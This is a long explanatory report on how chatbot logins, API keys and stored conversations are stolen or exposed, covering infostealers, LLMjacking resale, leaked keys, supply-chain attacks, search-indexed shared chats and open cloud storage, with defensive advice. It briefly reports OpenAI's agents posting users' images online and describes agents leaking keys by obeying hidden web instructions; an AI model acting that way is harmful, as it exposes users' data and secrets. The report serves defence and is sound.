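Providers say the stolen logins come from infected devices, not from their own systems. OpenAI said this in 2023 in response to Group-IB's count, as TechHQ's *ChatGPT accounts compromised, sold on the dark web* reported. Anthropic told its users in 2026 that it had no reason to think the malware was related to Claude. The form of the stolen data supports both companies' statements. An infostealer log contains one person's logins for many websites, whereas a theft from OpenAI's servers would yield many people's logins for OpenAI alone.

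The thieves may be getting more selective. In February 2026, Anschutz and another analyst, Nick Hyatt of GuidePoint Security, told Hurley that they had seen no sign of infostealers singling out AI tools. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* that by September, Anthropic believed someone was picking Claude sessions out of stolen data. Okta also found criminal software with a menu for selecting AI service tokens.

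### A flaw in OpenAI's browser

Sometimes the fault is in the provider's software. *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, by Pedhapati and sudi, describes a flaw in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with ChatGPT built in. The flaw let them control a victim's tabs, watch live browsing and capture login tokens for any site. They write that these tokens make it trivial to take over accounts on Facebook, Reddit or GitHub. They published the work through Hacktron, a security company that now looks for flaws for OpenAI.

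Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading what the user does on another. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026), an entry in a public register of software flaws, reports that Atlas, OpenAI's browser, gave special powers over the browser to pages at every address ending in openai.com, including a discussion forum. The forum had a cross-site scripting flaw, a bug that lets an outsider run code in a page as if the site's owner had written it. An attacker could use the forum to gain the powers that OpenAI had meant for itself.

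OpenAI fixed Atlas by limiting the special powers to addresses ending in chatgpt.com. The fixed version's number, 1.2025.288.15, seems to contain a date in October 2025, which would put the fix more than seven months before the public entry of June 2026. The fix leaves fewer pages for an attacker to exploit, but a similar bug on chatgpt.com could bring the problem back. INCIBE rates the flaw's severity as medium and mentions only browsing history and control of tabs. The researchers' account is more serious, but the two are compatible because websites often pass login tokens through web addresses, which browsing history records.

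The Atlas flaw exposed accounts on other websites through OpenAI's software, without breaking ChatGPT's own login. In March 2026 The Hacker News reported that a critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex had similarly exposed users' access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub.

### What the protections stop

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Phishing and password reuse | Theft of a session after login |
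| Device-bound session | Use of a copied token on another device | Malware that acts from the victim's own device |
| Login alert | Nothing directly, but it warns the owner | A thief with a copied token, who never logs in |
| Remote sign-out | Further use of a stolen session | Data already copied, and the next token if the malware remains |

A passkey replaces the password with a secret that stays on the user's devices or on a small hardware key. The device uses the secret only to answer a challenge from the real website, so a fake login page gets nothing it can reuse. ChatGPT offers passkeys, but OpenAI says that on a standard account, someone who has the password can still use it by choosing "Try another method". Anthropic's login page lists no passkey option for Claude, though a user who signs in through Google can protect the Google account with one. Gemini relies on the Google account,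 which supports passkeys, login alerts and remote sign-out.

In April 2026 OpenAI began letting users close the weaker routes into their accounts by opting in to a setting called Advanced Account Security. It turns off password login, email and text-message codes, and recovery by email or phone. Sessions expire sooner, and the owner gets an email about each login. Users need at least two passkeys or hardware keys, and recovering a locked account with a recovery key takes 48 hours, according to OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*. Users who lose all their passkeys, hardware keys and recovery keys may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't reset it. Accounts managed by a large employer can't use the setting. OpenAI made it compulsory for individual members of its programme for security researchers, who get more permissive models. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates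 hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* gives 1 September as the start date.

None of this stops an infostealer from copying a session, although shorter sessions give the thief less time. Device-bound sessions tie the session to a cryptographic key that stays on the device, so a copied token fails anywhere else. Okta says Chrome has supported them on Windows since version 145, released in March 2026, but each website has to adopt them too. OpenAI does not list them among the features of Advanced Account Security, and Anthropic's account help pages don't mention them. An earlier defence from Google encrypted the browser's stored data, but infostealer developers soon found ways around it.

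ChatGPT and Claude let users see where they are logged in and end those sessions remotely. According to OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*, signing out everywhere can take up to 30 minutes and does not cover connected apps or the command-line version of Codex. Anthropic says Claude signs out every browser and app immediately, but users have to remove access for Claude Code separately.

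Signing out achieves little while the malware remains on the computer, because the next login gives the thief a fresh token, as Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* points out. Malwarebytes therefore recommends removing the malware first, then securing the email account, then changing the passwords saved in the browser, and only then adding a payment card again. Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* tells users who spot an unfamiliar session to consider changing their password, but a Claude account doesn't have its own password, so the relevant one is for the email or Google account used to log in.

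## How are API keys stolen, and what are they used for?

An API key lets a program use a language model without anyone logging in. OpenAI answers any request that carries a valid key, so a thief who copies the key behind a shop's chatbot can send requests from another computer at the shop's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, a term that also covers breaking into a company's cloud account and running models there.

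A stolen API key is easier to abuse than a stolen chatbot account. Keys usually have no second factor, because a program running unattended has nobody to type in a code, and many keep working until the owner cancels them. The thief doesn't have to imitate the victim's browser, since requests made with a key normally come from a program.

The owner may also not notice the theft until the bill arrives. Unit 42 says many providers bill customers after they use the service and don't limit how many tokens an account can use, because a limit could interrupt a customer's work.

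### Where thieves find keys

Programmers often write a key into their code while testing it, then publish the code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. Deleting the key from the next version isn't enough, because GitHub keeps the earlier versions. In July 2025, Krebs on Security reported a similar mistake by an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, who leaked a key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

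Some set-up guides encourage users to store API keys where they can leak. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting language models to other software, and each connection needs a configuration file. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that the guides for popular MCP tools often tell users to put their key in that file, which many then publish with the rest of their code.

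Keys also leak through websites and apps. Visitors can read anything a page sends to their browser, which is how the chatbot plugin exposed its owners' OpenAI keys. Even a careful developer can make this error unknowingly, by keeping the key in a separate settings file that the tool for packaging the website then copies into the script that browsers download. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the home pages of about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services. Of the exposures they found in scripts, 62% were in such packaged files, so a search of the original source code would probably have missed them.

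Attackers also put malware into software that developers install. LiteLLM is a free program for sending requests to many companies' models in one format, so a computer that runs it may hold several providers' keys. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions on PyPI, the main download site for Python software. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware stole credentials and spread to clusters of servers. In their *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM's developers say they believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a tool they used to scan their code for security problems.

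Accounts differ on how long the altered versions were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* says PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, about three hours after the attack began. The longer figure is more plausible, because FutureSearch was the first to alert PyPI and, on Integrity360's timeline, discovered the attack at 11:48, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes had passed. The discovery was partly luck, because a fault in the malware had crashed FutureSearch's system.

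In November 2025, a larger attack of this kind, Shai-Hulud 2, hit JavaScript developers. GitGuardian examined the data the attackers had collected from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets. Each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Infostealers also steal keys from people's own computers, but 59% of the machines in this attack were servers that build and test software automatically.

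Thieves can also look in private systems that companies left open by accident. GitGuardian found 80,000 secrets in code servers and stores of packaged programs that anyone on the internet could reach. It also discovered that a flaw in Smithery.ai, a service that hosts MCP tools, gave access to the keys of thousands of customers. Companies are less careful with code they think is private. About 32% of the internal code repositories that GitGuardian monitored contained a secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

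Chatbots and agents are a newer source of stolen keys. Users paste keys into chats, where copies are hard to remove, but an agent can also expose a key that nobody pasted. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) examined skills, which are add-ons that outside developers write for AI agents, and found 1,708 security problems in 520 of them. Debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the problems. Programmers print these messages to check that their code works, and the agent's software copies whatever the skill prints into the model's context window. If a message includes a key, the model can repeat it in a reply or obey a web page's hidden instruction to send it out.

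### How many leaked keys still work?

GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81% from 2024. Leaked secrets of all kinds on public GitHub rose by 34%, to 28.65 million. The AI secrets included 113,000 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Leaked keys for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, increased faster than any other type.

The true rise in leaked AI keys was probably smaller than 81%. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, so it could recognise keys it would previously have missed or put in another category. But people also published 43% more code changes than the year before, and more of them were building software on top of language models, so a large part of the increase is probably real.

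AI coding assistants may have contributed to leaks of secrets such as API keys. In 2025, 3.2% of the code changes that people made with Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all changes. From April, changes made with Claude Code were about twice as long as the average, which could account for much of the difference. By December, the leak rate for Claude Code changes had fallen to about that of people working without AI.

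Owners or providers have already cancelled many leaked keys by the time anyone finds them. Researchers can check whether a key still works by sending the service a harmless request that needs a valid key. The share of keys that still worked varied by source.

| Where the secrets were | Who checked | Secrets found | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI keys on public websites | Demir and colleagues | 1,037 | 17.5% |
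| Packaged programs in stores left open | GitGuardian | 23,000 | 15% |
| Private code servers left open | GitGuardian | 57,000 | 12% |
| Machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2 | GitGuardian | 33,185 | At least 11.3% |
| MCP configuration files on GitHub | GitGuardian | 24,008 | 8.8% |

Only the first row is limited to keys for a language model provider. GitGuardian counted 1.28 million AI secrets but didn't report what share of them worked. If that share was between the lowest and highest rates in the table, 110,000 to 220,000 of them were usable when found, but this is a rough guess because providers differ in how quickly they cancel leaked keys.

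Valid leaked keys can keep working for years. Of the secrets GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, over 64% still worked when it retested them in January 2026. One headline in its report applies the 64% figure to all secrets leaked in 2022, but GitGuardian retested only the confirmed ones. The retested set includes secrets of every kind, and most of today's AI services hardly existed in 2022, so the rate for AI keys may differ.

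When told about a leak, many owners take the key off the page without cancelling it, so copies that thieves or web archives have already made still work. Demir and colleagues emailed the organisations whose keys they had found and checked the websites and keys every day for two weeks. The number of exposed keys fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Exposures of OpenAI keys fell by 71%, the largest drop among the 14 services, but many websites removed the key and left it active.

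### The trade in stolen access

The security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who stole cloud credentials by exploiting a known flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and then used the credentials to look for language models they could run. They targeted ten cloud-hosted model services. According to Sysdig, they meant to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid.

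Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports a tenfold increase in model requests by attackers in July 2024. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* says most of the prompts that Sysdig saw were for role-playing conversations. Some users were in Russia, where major technology companies have restricted access to their models, and used stolen cloud credentials to get around the restriction.

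Other buyers want material that the provider forbids. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft did not know the members' names at first, according to Tech Monitor, but in February 2025 it named four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources. In the amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) alleges that the defendants used these credentials with custom software to break into its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* says the material they allegedly produced included non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. These are one side's allegations in a civil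 case.

Stolen keys also help with jailbreaking, because an attacker who has several can switch to another each time the provider bans an account, and the provider will first suspect the key's owner.

By 2026, the trade in stolen keys included "transfer stations", which Unit 42 describes as websites that sell access to many companies' models at a fraction of the official price. Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. The station runs free software that forwards each customer's request to the real provider using a working key from its collection. If the provider cancels one key, the software switches to another, so the customer may not notice. Many customers are developers looking for a bargain, but the station can send their requests to a cheaper model than the one they paid for, or search their prompts for secrets to steal.

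Some attackers get access without stealing a key. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes criminals who look for model servers with little or no login protection, test whether they work, and then resell access to them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published in November 2026, draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. According to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, thieves ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day at some victims, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before they were cut off. Some criminals now specialise in breaking in and others in reselling the access. Google expects them to prefer this trade to cryptojacking, in which thieves use a victim's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

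*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and passed almost $1 million in costs to a single victim. The reseller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much, so the victim may well have lost far more than the thieves earned. In several of Google's cases, the intruders turned on the cloud provider's language models, which the victim had never enabled, so even a company that doesn't use AI can get a large bill for it.

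Unit 42 has also handled cases with nearly $1 million in charges. In some, attackers had added an exposed key to a transfer station within minutes. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of getting the money back. When thieves hijacked Claude users' accounts in 2026, Anthropic refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised, but those were personal accounts and the sums were much smaller.

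The bills in these reports are probably not typical. They come from companies that lost enough to call in specialists, so someone who notices an extra $200 on a bill and cancels the key is unlikely to appear in either report. Google and Unit 42's owner also both sell security services.

### Does a stolen key open stored data?

An API key from a model provider usually lets a thief send new prompts but not read old chats, whether those chats are stored in someone's ChatGPT account or in a shop's own database.

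However, some providers let developers store files, saved replies and customised models in the same account as the key, and a key with full permissions may give access to them. If the shop has uploaded its customer records so that its chatbot can search them, a thief with such a key might be able to download the records or question the chatbot about them. GitGuardian is particularly concerned about access tokens for Coze, a tool for building agents, because they often carry broad permissions over the whole account.

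Cloud credentials are more dangerous than model keys because a company may keep everything in the same cloud. Demir and colleagues found Amazon credentials belonging to one of the world's most important banks on a public web page. The credentials gave full control of several services, including databases and the store where the bank kept other secrets. An intruder looking only for access to language models could also take the data and secrets held in those services.

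Keys for the services that people connect to their chatbots can also expose a lot of private data. The same researchers found 119 working GitHub keys, which opened 9,720 code collections, 4,270 of them private. One of the keys opened 3,496 collections. GitGuardian found a key for the note-taking service Notion that exposed a healthcare company's entire internal documentation. The key was in the public files of someone using OpenClaw, an AI assistant that became popular in January 2026.

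### What a theft costs

The loss from a stolen model key depends on how fast the thief uses it, what the model costs and how long the key keeps working:

loss = tokens per minute × price per token × minutes until revocation.

In one of Google's cases, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 1,000 a minute. A thief who makes 1,000 requests a minute, each using 10,000 tokens, would use 10 million tokens a minute. Requests easily reach that size when each one includes a long document or conversation. If the model costs $10 per million tokens, a round figure for prompts and replies together, the shop would lose $100 a minute.

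| What happens | Loss |
|---|---|
| The shop cancels the key after a week | $1,008,000 |
| After a three-day weekend | $432,000 |
| After one day | $144,000 |
| After one hour | $6,000 |
| After 15 minutes | $1,500 |
| A $500 spending cap stops the key at once | $500 |
| A $500 spending cap takes effect 30 minutes late | $3,500 |

The one-day figure is in line with Google's cases, in which some victims ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Using a model that costs half as much would halve every figure except those that depend on the cap.

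Fast detection matters because the loss grows by the same amount every minute. If an alert leads someone to cancel the key after 15 minutes instead of a day, the loss is 99% smaller. But that person has to read the alert and know how to cancel the key, which may take much longer on a Sunday night.

A spending cap limits losses even when no one is awake to respond. If the cap is C and the provider takes d minutes to notice that spending has reached it, the loss can't exceed C plus the cost of d minutes of use. The delay matters when spending is fast. In the example, the thief reaches the $500 cap in five minutes, and the 30-minute delay adds $3,000, six times the cap.

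If a thief uses up the budget, a spending cap also takes the shop's own chatbot offline until the shop issues a new key and raises the limit. Some businesses may prefer to risk a larger bill, and many providers seem to assume that their customers do.

A rate limit partly avoids this problem. If the shop's chatbot never needs more than 100,000 tokens a minute, the shop can set that as the maximum. The thief can then spend at most $1 a minute, or $1,440 a day, which gives the shop time to react. The chatbot may slow down in the meantime, because the thief and the shop's customers share the same allowance.

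These limits don't stop a thief who controls the account where they are set. Unit 42 has seen attackers use stolen developer accounts to create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off alerts. In one of Google's cases, the attacker kept creating and deleting temporary accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing. Cancelling one key does little in such a case until the owner regains control of the whole cloud account.

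### Making a stolen key less useful

Unit 42 recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived credentials. The shop's program proves its identity to the provider and receives a credential that works for, say, an hour. A thief who later finds a copy in old code can't use it, because it has expired. A thief who steals a fresh one can still use it for up to an hour, which would cost $6,000 in the example. Malware that stays on the server can collect each new credential as it arrives.

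Narrow permissions limit what someone can do with a working key. The owner can restrict it to one cheap model and deny it access to stored files. If the provider allows it, the owner can also restrict the key to requests from the company's own network. This is one of the strongest protections against resale, because a transfer station sends its requests from somewhere else. The network restriction is harder to use for an app that runs on millions of phones, but such an app should send its requests through the company's server anyway and never contain the key.

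Secret scanning is meant to catch a key before it becomes public. GitHub's Push Protection checks new code for strings in the format of known keys and blocks the upload if it finds one. This works only for known formats, and GitGuardian says keys from new AI companies, such as DeepSeek, are more likely to get through. A company also has to scan its finished website, because Demir and colleagues found many keys there that weren't visible in the source code.

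After a key has leaked, automatic revocation is the only response that can match the thieves' speed. A scanner reports the key to the provider, which cancels it without waiting for the owner. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure respond to public leaks by disabling the key, notifying the owner or both. Notification alone is slow. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million free warnings in 2025, but many owners do nothing because they've copied the key into so many programs that they don't know what will break if they cancel it. Automatic revocation may break those programs, so a provider has to weigh a few hours of a customer's lost business against the bill the thieves might run up. Using a separate key for each program makes that decision easier, because cancelling one key affects only one program.

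An agent's API key is safest outside the model. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* evaluates a design in which a vault, a protected store for secrets, handles the key when the agent calls another service. If the model never reads the key, neither a jailbreak nor a hidden instruction can make the model reveal it in a reply. An attacker who controls the agent can still misuse the connection while it's open, so the key also needs narrow permissions.

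Developers can guard against some poisoned packages by specifying the exact version of everything they install. LiteLLM says this is why the attack did not affect customers who used its official packaged version. Specifying versions also delays security updates, which someone then has to review and install by hand.

Companies that don't use language models also need to watch for model services being activated in their cloud accounts. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident, because it means someone has already got into the account, and that access may be a bigger problem than the bill.

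## How does stored chat history become public?

Strangers can sometimes read a user's conversations without stealing a password, session token or API key. A software fault can show one user's data to another, a sharing feature can put a conversation on the open web, and a company can leave its storage open to anyone who finds the address. A passkey doesn't prevent these exposures because none of them involves breaking into the user's account.

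A few exposures happened in other ways. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own AI agents posted more than 50 ChatGPT users' images online. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, exposed some chats from the note-taking service Notion.

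### A caching fault in ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of a stranger's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and traced the leak, which Moia and colleagues cite, to an open-source component called redis-py. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains how the fault worked.

ChatGPT's servers kept frequently needed user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that they didn't have to query the main database for every request. They reached the cache through Redis-py, which kept a pool of open connections that all users' requests shared. For each request, the server took a connection from the pool, sent the request, read the reply and put the connection back.

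A user's chat titles can leak if the user closes the browser tab while the server is fetching them from the cache. The server cancels the request, but if it has already sent the query and not yet read the reply, the titles stay in the connection. The server returns that connection to the pool and later uses it for another user's request. The first reply it reads may then be the first user's titles.

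Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type of data for the new request, so the server returned an error and the user had to try again. When the type matched, the server accepted the answer as valid and showed it to the wrong person. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI had changed its server and accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made these mix-ups more likely.

Besides the titles, some users may have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation if both people were active at about the same time. The fault may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These details included names, email and payment addresses, and the card's type, expiry date and last four digits, but not its full number.

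The 1.2% figure covers only paying subscribers who were active during those nine hours, and it counts everyone whose details could have appeared, whether or not anybody saw them. A stranger could have seen them only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting the subscription page in that period, so OpenAI believes that extremely few people's data reached someone else. It gave no comparable share for chat titles, which matter more to people worried about their conversations.

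OpenAI reported no fraud. The fault was of little use to thieves because they could not choose whose data appeared. However, a name, an email address and part of a card number would help someone write a convincing phishing message.

OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch, notified the affected users and searched its logs to confirm that messages were available only to the right people. Repairing the library took several attempts, according to selfboot.cn (2023), an engineer's blog. OpenAI also added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. This check is probably the most valuable change, because it should catch a mix-up even if a different component causes it.

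### Shared links in search engines

When a user clicks "Share", the chatbot saves a copy of the conversation as a web page with its own address. The address is too long and random to guess, but anyone who has it can read the page without logging in.

Search engines find pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and record the contents of the pages they reach. A crawler can reach a shared conversation once its address appears on a page the crawler visits, such as a forum, a social media post or a page on the chatbot's own website. The owner of the site that hosts the conversation can keep it out of search results with a "noindex" tag, an instruction in the page's code. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, Google removes a page from its search results entirely once its crawler has read this tag, even if other sites link to the page.

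ChatGPT users had some warning that search engines might list their chats. Until at least 26 April 2025, OpenAI's help page said that search engines did not index shared links. Archived copies quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* show that by 28 April, OpenAI had changed the page to explain that users could turn indexing on. The sharing window had an unticked checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with "Allows it to be shown in web searches" written underneath.

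Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, thinks it was reasonable to misunderstand this, though many people were baffled that anyone could. "Discoverable" is jargon, and "web searches" makes sense only to someone who knows that search engines keep an index and that ChatGPT can control what goes into it. People also tick boxes without reading them. Hardly anyone would want a private chat to appear on Google, so a user might well assume the option meant something else.

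Clearer wording might not have prevented much accidental sharing. Meta's AI app had a button labelled "Post to feed" and a note saying that anyone could see the result, but people still posted humiliating conversations by mistake. Willison praises this wording but notes that Meta might have improved it only recently, possibly after those posts, so the example is weak evidence.

The magazine Fast Company first found about 4,500 searchable ChatGPT conversations. A researcher then downloaded nearly 100,000, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. The downloaded conversations included discussions of confidential contracts and relationship problems, along with many requests to write LinkedIn posts.

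OpenAI removed the checkbox on 31 July 2025. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, announced the removal (Malwarebytes, *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google*, 2025). OpenAI also added noindex tags to the shared pages and asked Google to remove them, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, and tens of thousands of links disappeared from the search results.

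By then the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, had many of the conversations. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) counted about 110,000 there. Most were harmless, but in one a lawyer for an energy company asked how to get the lowest price for land from an indigenous community in the Amazon. Mark Graham, who runs the Archive's collection of web pages, said it would probably honour a request from OpenAI to exclude the shared chats, but that OpenAI had not made one. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports a larger count across several chatbots.

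xAI's chatbot, Grok, gave its users no such choice. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reports that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats by August 2025. When a user clicked "Share", Grok published the link on its website, where search engines could find it, with no warning that this would happen. The chats included medical questions, business details and at least one password. The magazine Forbes contacted two of the users, and neither had known that their chats were public. xAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's questions.

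ChatGPT had far more users than Grok but fewer indexed chats in these counts. OpenAI's checkbox therefore seems to have kept many users from publishing chats by accident, although the counts used different methods and covered different periods.

The same thing happened with Claude in July 2026, when members of a Reddit forum found that a particular Google search listed many shared conversations. Nolan (2026) reports in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that some contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Within days the chats stopped appearing in such searches, but anyone with the link could still open many of them. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) found that Google was still listing artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with Claude.

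Anthropic responded that users control what they share, and that search engines find a link only after someone has posted it publicly. This may accurately describe how the links got out, but TechSpot points out that Claude's sharing window described the audience as "anyone with the link", without a clear warning about search engines. A person who sends a link to one colleague can't tell from those words that the conversation could become searchable if the colleague posts the link online.

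Anthropic could also have done more to keep the pages out of search results. After a smaller case in 2025, it told Forbes that it blocked search engines' crawlers, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. Blocking crawlers is unreliable because Google can list an address it finds on another site without reading the page, and a blocked crawler can't read a noindex tag. According to Notebookcheck, the pages shared in 2026 had no such tag. Adding one takes little work and still lets people send each other links, so chatbot companies have little reason to leave it out.

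According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, shared pages are no longer intended to be indexed by search engines. Anyone who has a link shared from a personal account can still open it, and users can't set an expiry date or limit the link to particular people.

Journalists, researchers and the Archive all read and copied these conversations. There is much less evidence of misuse, and none of these reports identifies anyone who lost money or faced blackmail because of an indexed chat. The wallet keys are the most worrying detail, because anyone who reads one can take the money, and the owner can't cancel the key.

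### Open storage at 302.ai and DeepSeek

302.ai is an aggregator, a single service that gives people access to many companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. In October 2026, Cybernews, a security news site with its own research team, reported that a 302.ai storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud was open to the public.

Cybernews's researchers counted 17.6 million files, totaling 22.72 terabytes, in the 302.ai leak, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the same number of files, but *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a higher one. The lower count is probably the right one, because Tech Times UK attributes it directly to Cybernews's researchers and breaks down the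 total size.

Cybernews found more than 144,000 chat logs, which made up less than 1% of the exposed files, and another 26,000 compressed archives that held conversation summaries, prompts, replies and attached files. Images, video and audio made up about 98% of the data by size. The number of people affected is unknown, since one person can have hundreds of chats.

Each log contained the user's prompts and the model's replies, along with the time, model and cost. Some also contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which users had probably typed in. Several came from a customer support chatbot run for a well-known maker of sex dolls. Many of the customers who wrote to the manufacturer had probably never heard of 302.ai.

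302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews thinks the exposure was probably accidental, and it found no evidence that criminals had accessed or downloaded any of the data. This is only mildly reassuring, because the best evidence would be the storage area's access records, if 302.ai kept any, and outside researchers can't normally see those.

DeepSeek made a similar mistake in January 2025, as its R1 model was making the company famous. The cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public systems and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, dating back to 6 January, with chats and API keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

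DeepSeek's exposure was smaller than 302.ai's but in one way more dangerous, because outsiders could run commands on its database as well as read it. Wiz says an intruder could have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might have been able to read passwords and other files on the server. The exposed keys might also have given access to other systems. Wiz inferred these risks from the type of access it had and ran no intrusive commands to test them. It reported no theft, but anyone else who had looked could have found the database just as quickly.

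### Do small companies leak more?

302.ai is one of several little-known companies that have left chatbot data exposed. Others include makers of wrapper apps, which put their own interface on a model rented from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The largest known leak was at Chat & Ask AI, a wrapper app with more than 50 million users. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that the leak also exposed data from other apps by the same developer, Codeway.

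An independent researcher known as Harry found the leak. Codeway had set up Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, in a way that let outsiders register as authenticated users and read the app's stored data. According to 404 Media, Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million people and analysed a sample of one million. Users' files contained their complete chat histories.

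*AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records* (Cluley, 2024) describes an earlier case at a company that builds chatbots for businesses. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (Today's General Counsel) covers Vyro AI, an AI app developer that exposed logs containing tokens a thief could have used to take over users' accounts.

| Company | Its business | Year found | What was open | Who found it |
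|---|---|---|---|---|
| WotNot | Chatbots for other businesses | 2024 | 346,000 files, including passport scans | Cybernews |
| DeepSeek | Its own models and chatbot | 2025 | Over a million log entries | Wiz |
| Vyro AI | AI apps | 2025 | Several days of logs, with login tokens | Cybernews |
| Codeway | Wrapper app | 2026 | 300 million messages | Harry |
| 302.ai | Aggregator | 2026 | 17.6 million files | Cybernews |

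Four of the five are resellers, app makers or chatbot builders, but that doesn't show that such companies are more careless than large providers. Suppose there are 2,000 small chatbot companies, each with a 1% chance of a leak in any year, and five large providers, each with a 10% chance. On average, the small companies will have 20 leaks a year and the large providers will have one every two years. A list of these leaks would include about 40 from small companies for every one from a large provider, even though each large provider is ten times as likely to have a leak.

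The way people find leaks makes the known cases even less representative. Cybernews found three of the five, and a team that searches the internet for open storage will mostly find leaks of that kind. Outsiders can't see a fault like ChatGPT's in 2023 unless users notice a stranger's data. A large provider may also fix a flaw that a researcher reported privately and never disclose it. But journalists pay more attention to well-known companies, so a leak at an app with a few thousand users may get no coverage. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

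Harry's follow-up work is better evidence because it gives a rate. Harry built a tool to check other apps for the Firebase error and found it in 103 of 200 iPhone apps, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. If the 200 were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 45% and 58%. But if Harry picked apps that seemed likely to have the error, the rate for all apps could be much lower. The test also covered only one kind of mistake, and there is no comparable figure for the large providers.

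A small reseller or wrapper app is probably more likely than a large provider to leave its storage open. It has fewer security staff, and a single wrong setting can expose everything it holds. These services also add another place where a conversation can leak. If someone uses Claude through a wrapper app, the app's developer may keep a full copy of the chat, regardless of what Anthropic does with its own copy.

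Large providers have a worse record with sharing features. ChatGPT, Grok, Claude, Meta's AI app and, in 2023, Google's Bard have all exposed private conversations to strangers through these features. Choosing a well-known chatbot therefore protects people against only some of these leaks.

### What an affected person or firm can still do

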